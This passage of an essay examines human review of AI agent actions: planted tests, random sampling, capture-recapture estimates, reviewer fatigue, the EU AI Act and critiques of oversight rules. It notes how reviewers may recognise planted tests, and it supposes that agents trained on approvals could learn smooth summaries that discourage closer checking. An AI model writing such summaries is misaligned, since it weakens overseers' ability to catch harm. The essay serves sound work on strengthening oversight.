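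The benefit could also be smaller for agents. In the students' search, the tests raised the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are dangerous and 2% of requests are planted, reviewers would still see a real or planted danger only about 2% of the time.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

If reviewers can recognise a planted test, their scores will be too high. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

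These flaws seem to have a fairly small effect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover unrealistic scenarios.

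Reviewers of agents could find tests easier to recognise, because a planted command might name a folder that doesn't exist in the project or have nothing to do with the agent's task. Anthropic's method of replacing a real prompt partway through a session puts the test in a natural place, but the dangerous command still has to fit what the agent was doing.

Telling people that something isn't a test can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has no planted image. Airports therefore still need covert tests. A team that reviews agents could likewise wait until the end of the day to reveal some of its tests.

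Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, and Anthropic didn't report any for its testers. A team can collect this data by also planting some harmless requests that look alarming.

### Sampling what nobody reviewed

Planted tests measure how well reviewers perform, but most agent actions never reach a reviewer. To find out what the system is letting through, people have to check a random sample of the actions it approved automatically.

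If a proportion p of these actions is dangerous, a random sample of n actions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing none. For a sample of 3,000, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So if people check 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in every million. At two minutes per action, the check would take 100 hours.

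That calculation holds only if the people checking the sample notice every dangerous action. The limit rises to about 1,700 in a million if they catch 60%, and to more than 7,000 if they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

A team can learn more from the same 3,000 checks by concentrating them where dangerous actions are likely. Suppose 20,000 of a million approved actions send data outside the company. A random sample would include about 60 of them, and if none of those 60 were dangerous, up to about 1,000 of the 20,000 plausibly still could be. If the team instead takes half its sample from this group and finds no dangerous actions, that upper limit falls to about 40. Because fewer checks are left for the other 980,000 actions, the upper limit for them rises from about 1,000 to about 2,000.

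### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When two reviewers find dangerous actions, an organisation can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose two people independently check the same log. Ana finds 30 dangerous actions, Ben finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. Ben found 12 of Ana's 30, which suggests that he catches 40% of dangerous actions. If his 20 are 40% of the total, there are 50. Together they found 38 different ones, so they probably both missed about 12. In general:

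estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The method relies on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If some dangerous actions are obvious and others subtle, both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones. The large overlap between their findings makes each reviewer look more thorough than they are, so the estimate is too low.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers can be used to check the method because the number of dangerous commands was known. People refused 143 and the automated reviewer blocked 937, including 137 that people also refused. From these counts, the method gives a total of about 978 dangerous commands. People and the automated reviewer together stopped 943, so by this estimate both missed about 35. The true number was 110, more than three times as many. Their errors were only moderately related, so the estimate could be much less accurate with two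 copies of the same model, whose errors may be more closely related.

The estimate can also be too high if the two reviewers notice different kinds of danger, as a security engineer and a lawyer may, because few of their findings will overlap. False alarms have a similar effect if the reviewers flag different harmless actions, so someone has to confirm each finding before applying the formula.

### Does reviewing agents make people worse at it?

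A low catch rate doesn't show why reviewers miss problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between information that isn't available to a reviewer, information the reviewer fails to notice, and information the reviewer misinterprets. Even a rested expert would miss a dangerous script if the request showed only the script's name.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents gradually damages the abilities people need to oversee them. Agents produce more information than people can follow, so users rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Users also practise the underlying work less and lose the skill to judge it.

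If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage closer checking. Approval rates would then rise even as review got worse.

The argument extends Bainbridge's to agents and is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their experience and on early research into people who write essays with AI. None of the studies they describe measures the catch rate of the same agent reviewers over several months. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a complicated plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show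 that people will fail to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for several warning signs:

- Reviewers spend less time on requests while their approval rate stays the same, or no longer take longer over complicated ones.
- They disagree with the agent less often, especially on complex work.
- They stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.
- They miss planted errors.

Reviews may also get faster because the reviewer has learned the job, and disagreements should become less frequent if the agent has improved. Missed planted errors are therefore the strongest of these signs that review is failing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Using it that way would also give reviewers a reason to game the measures.

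Recommended measures include regular breaks, task rotation, shifts for long-running work, and regular practice without AI. The recommendations also include interfaces that prompt reviewers to think at the right moment, for example by asking what assumption an approval depends on. Grouping related actions and checking simple properties automatically would leave reviewers more time for difficult decisions.

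Mitchell and colleagues don't test these remedies themselves. Other researchers have tested some of them or close relatives, mostly outside agent review:

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour break | people watching Mackworth's clock | detection recovered completely |
| Planted tests | students searching for letters | they found more rare targets, but not of a kind that was never planted |
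| Training about automation errors | students on a simulated flight | they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events |
| Fewer requests | people supervising a simulated assistant | they did no better with ten requests than with 18 |
| Report on what a command changed | an AI reviewer | it let less harm through and blocked far fewer harmless tasks |

Some evidence from working airports suggests that long sessions are a problem. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed positions about every 20 minutes, but the study had no comparison group that stayed in one position, so it can't show whether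 rotation helped. None of the studies above tests rotation, or practice without AI, on people who review agents.

Deceiving reviewers about their performance might also work. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told people that they had missed some targets, which made them more willing to report rare ones. But an employer that did this would probably lose its reviewers' trust once they found out. Planted tests can make danger seem more common without lying about anyone's performance.

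### Should people approve routine actions at all?

Anthropic and OpenAI instead have automated reviewers handle routine approvals. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, describes a similar plan in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. As Cognizant trusts its agents more, it lets them make more decisions on their own, and one agent can check another's work and call in a person.

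Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, so they are less opposed to this than their title suggests. They differ over the later effect on those people. Someone who sees only the hardest cases gets less practice with ordinary ones, and may not know what a normal case looks like. In the same TechTarget article, the analyst Fern Halper points out that AI agents in call centres now do much of the work that used to teach junior staff how to handle difficult cases.

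The existing evidence favours machines for reviewing routine commands. Asking people to approve hundreds of these commands mainly to preserve their skills would be a poor use of their time, especially since clicking "approve" isn't much practice. It would be better to automate these approvals and spend some of the saved time on unaided work, reviewing random samples and planted tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without the machine's help, which would show whether their skills were fading.

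### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal duties. Article 14(4) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

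Knowing that a machine can be wrong is fairly weak protection against following its mistakes. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their automated aid could be wrong, but they still followed more than half of its wrong instructions. Article 14(4) doesn't set a minimum catch rate, but an organisation could go further by planting similar errors with and without a machine's recommendation and comparing reviewers' catch rates. If reviewers catch 80% without a recommendation but 50% when the machine labels the action safe, automation bias is a serious problem, however much training they have had.

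Reviewers also have little practical power to intervene if doing so makes them miss their targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system must not harm a reviewer's career, even when managers measure how many cases people process.

These duties, like the two-person rule, don't take effect until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, those include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, but an ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't.

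### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The rules then create a false sense of security. A government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, even though that official rarely corrects it.

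Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of dangerous commands, are a good example of the failure Green describes. It is harder to show that an oversight rule causes an organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. A defender of the AI Act could also reply that human oversight is only one of its requirements, alongside risk management, data and accuracy, and that a reviewer who catches some errors is better than none. That reply is convincing only if the organisation doesn't weaken its other protections because it has a human reviewer.

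Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it, rather than simply remove people. For an AI agent, planting dangerous test actions in a realistic review workload could provide some of that evidence. If reviewers missed most of them, the organisation would have to restrict what the agent can do instead of adding another approval step.

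In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers. An approval log makes this easy because it contains the name of whoever approved the harmful action, such as a command that deleted a database.

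Arguably, someone has to be responsible, and people may take more care over decisions they know they will answer for. Dan Leiva, founder of an AI advisory firm, tells TechTarget that companies should name the person responsible and let that person stop the system without penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar condition, that a system's behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood and could influence it.

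A reviewer who had ten seconds, a queue of 200 requests and a command that didn't reveal its effects wouldn't have had a real chance to prevent the damage. If the log also recorded what the reviewer could see, how long they had and how many cases were waiting, investigators could tell whether the reviewer had such a chance or whether the blame belongs with the people who designed the job.
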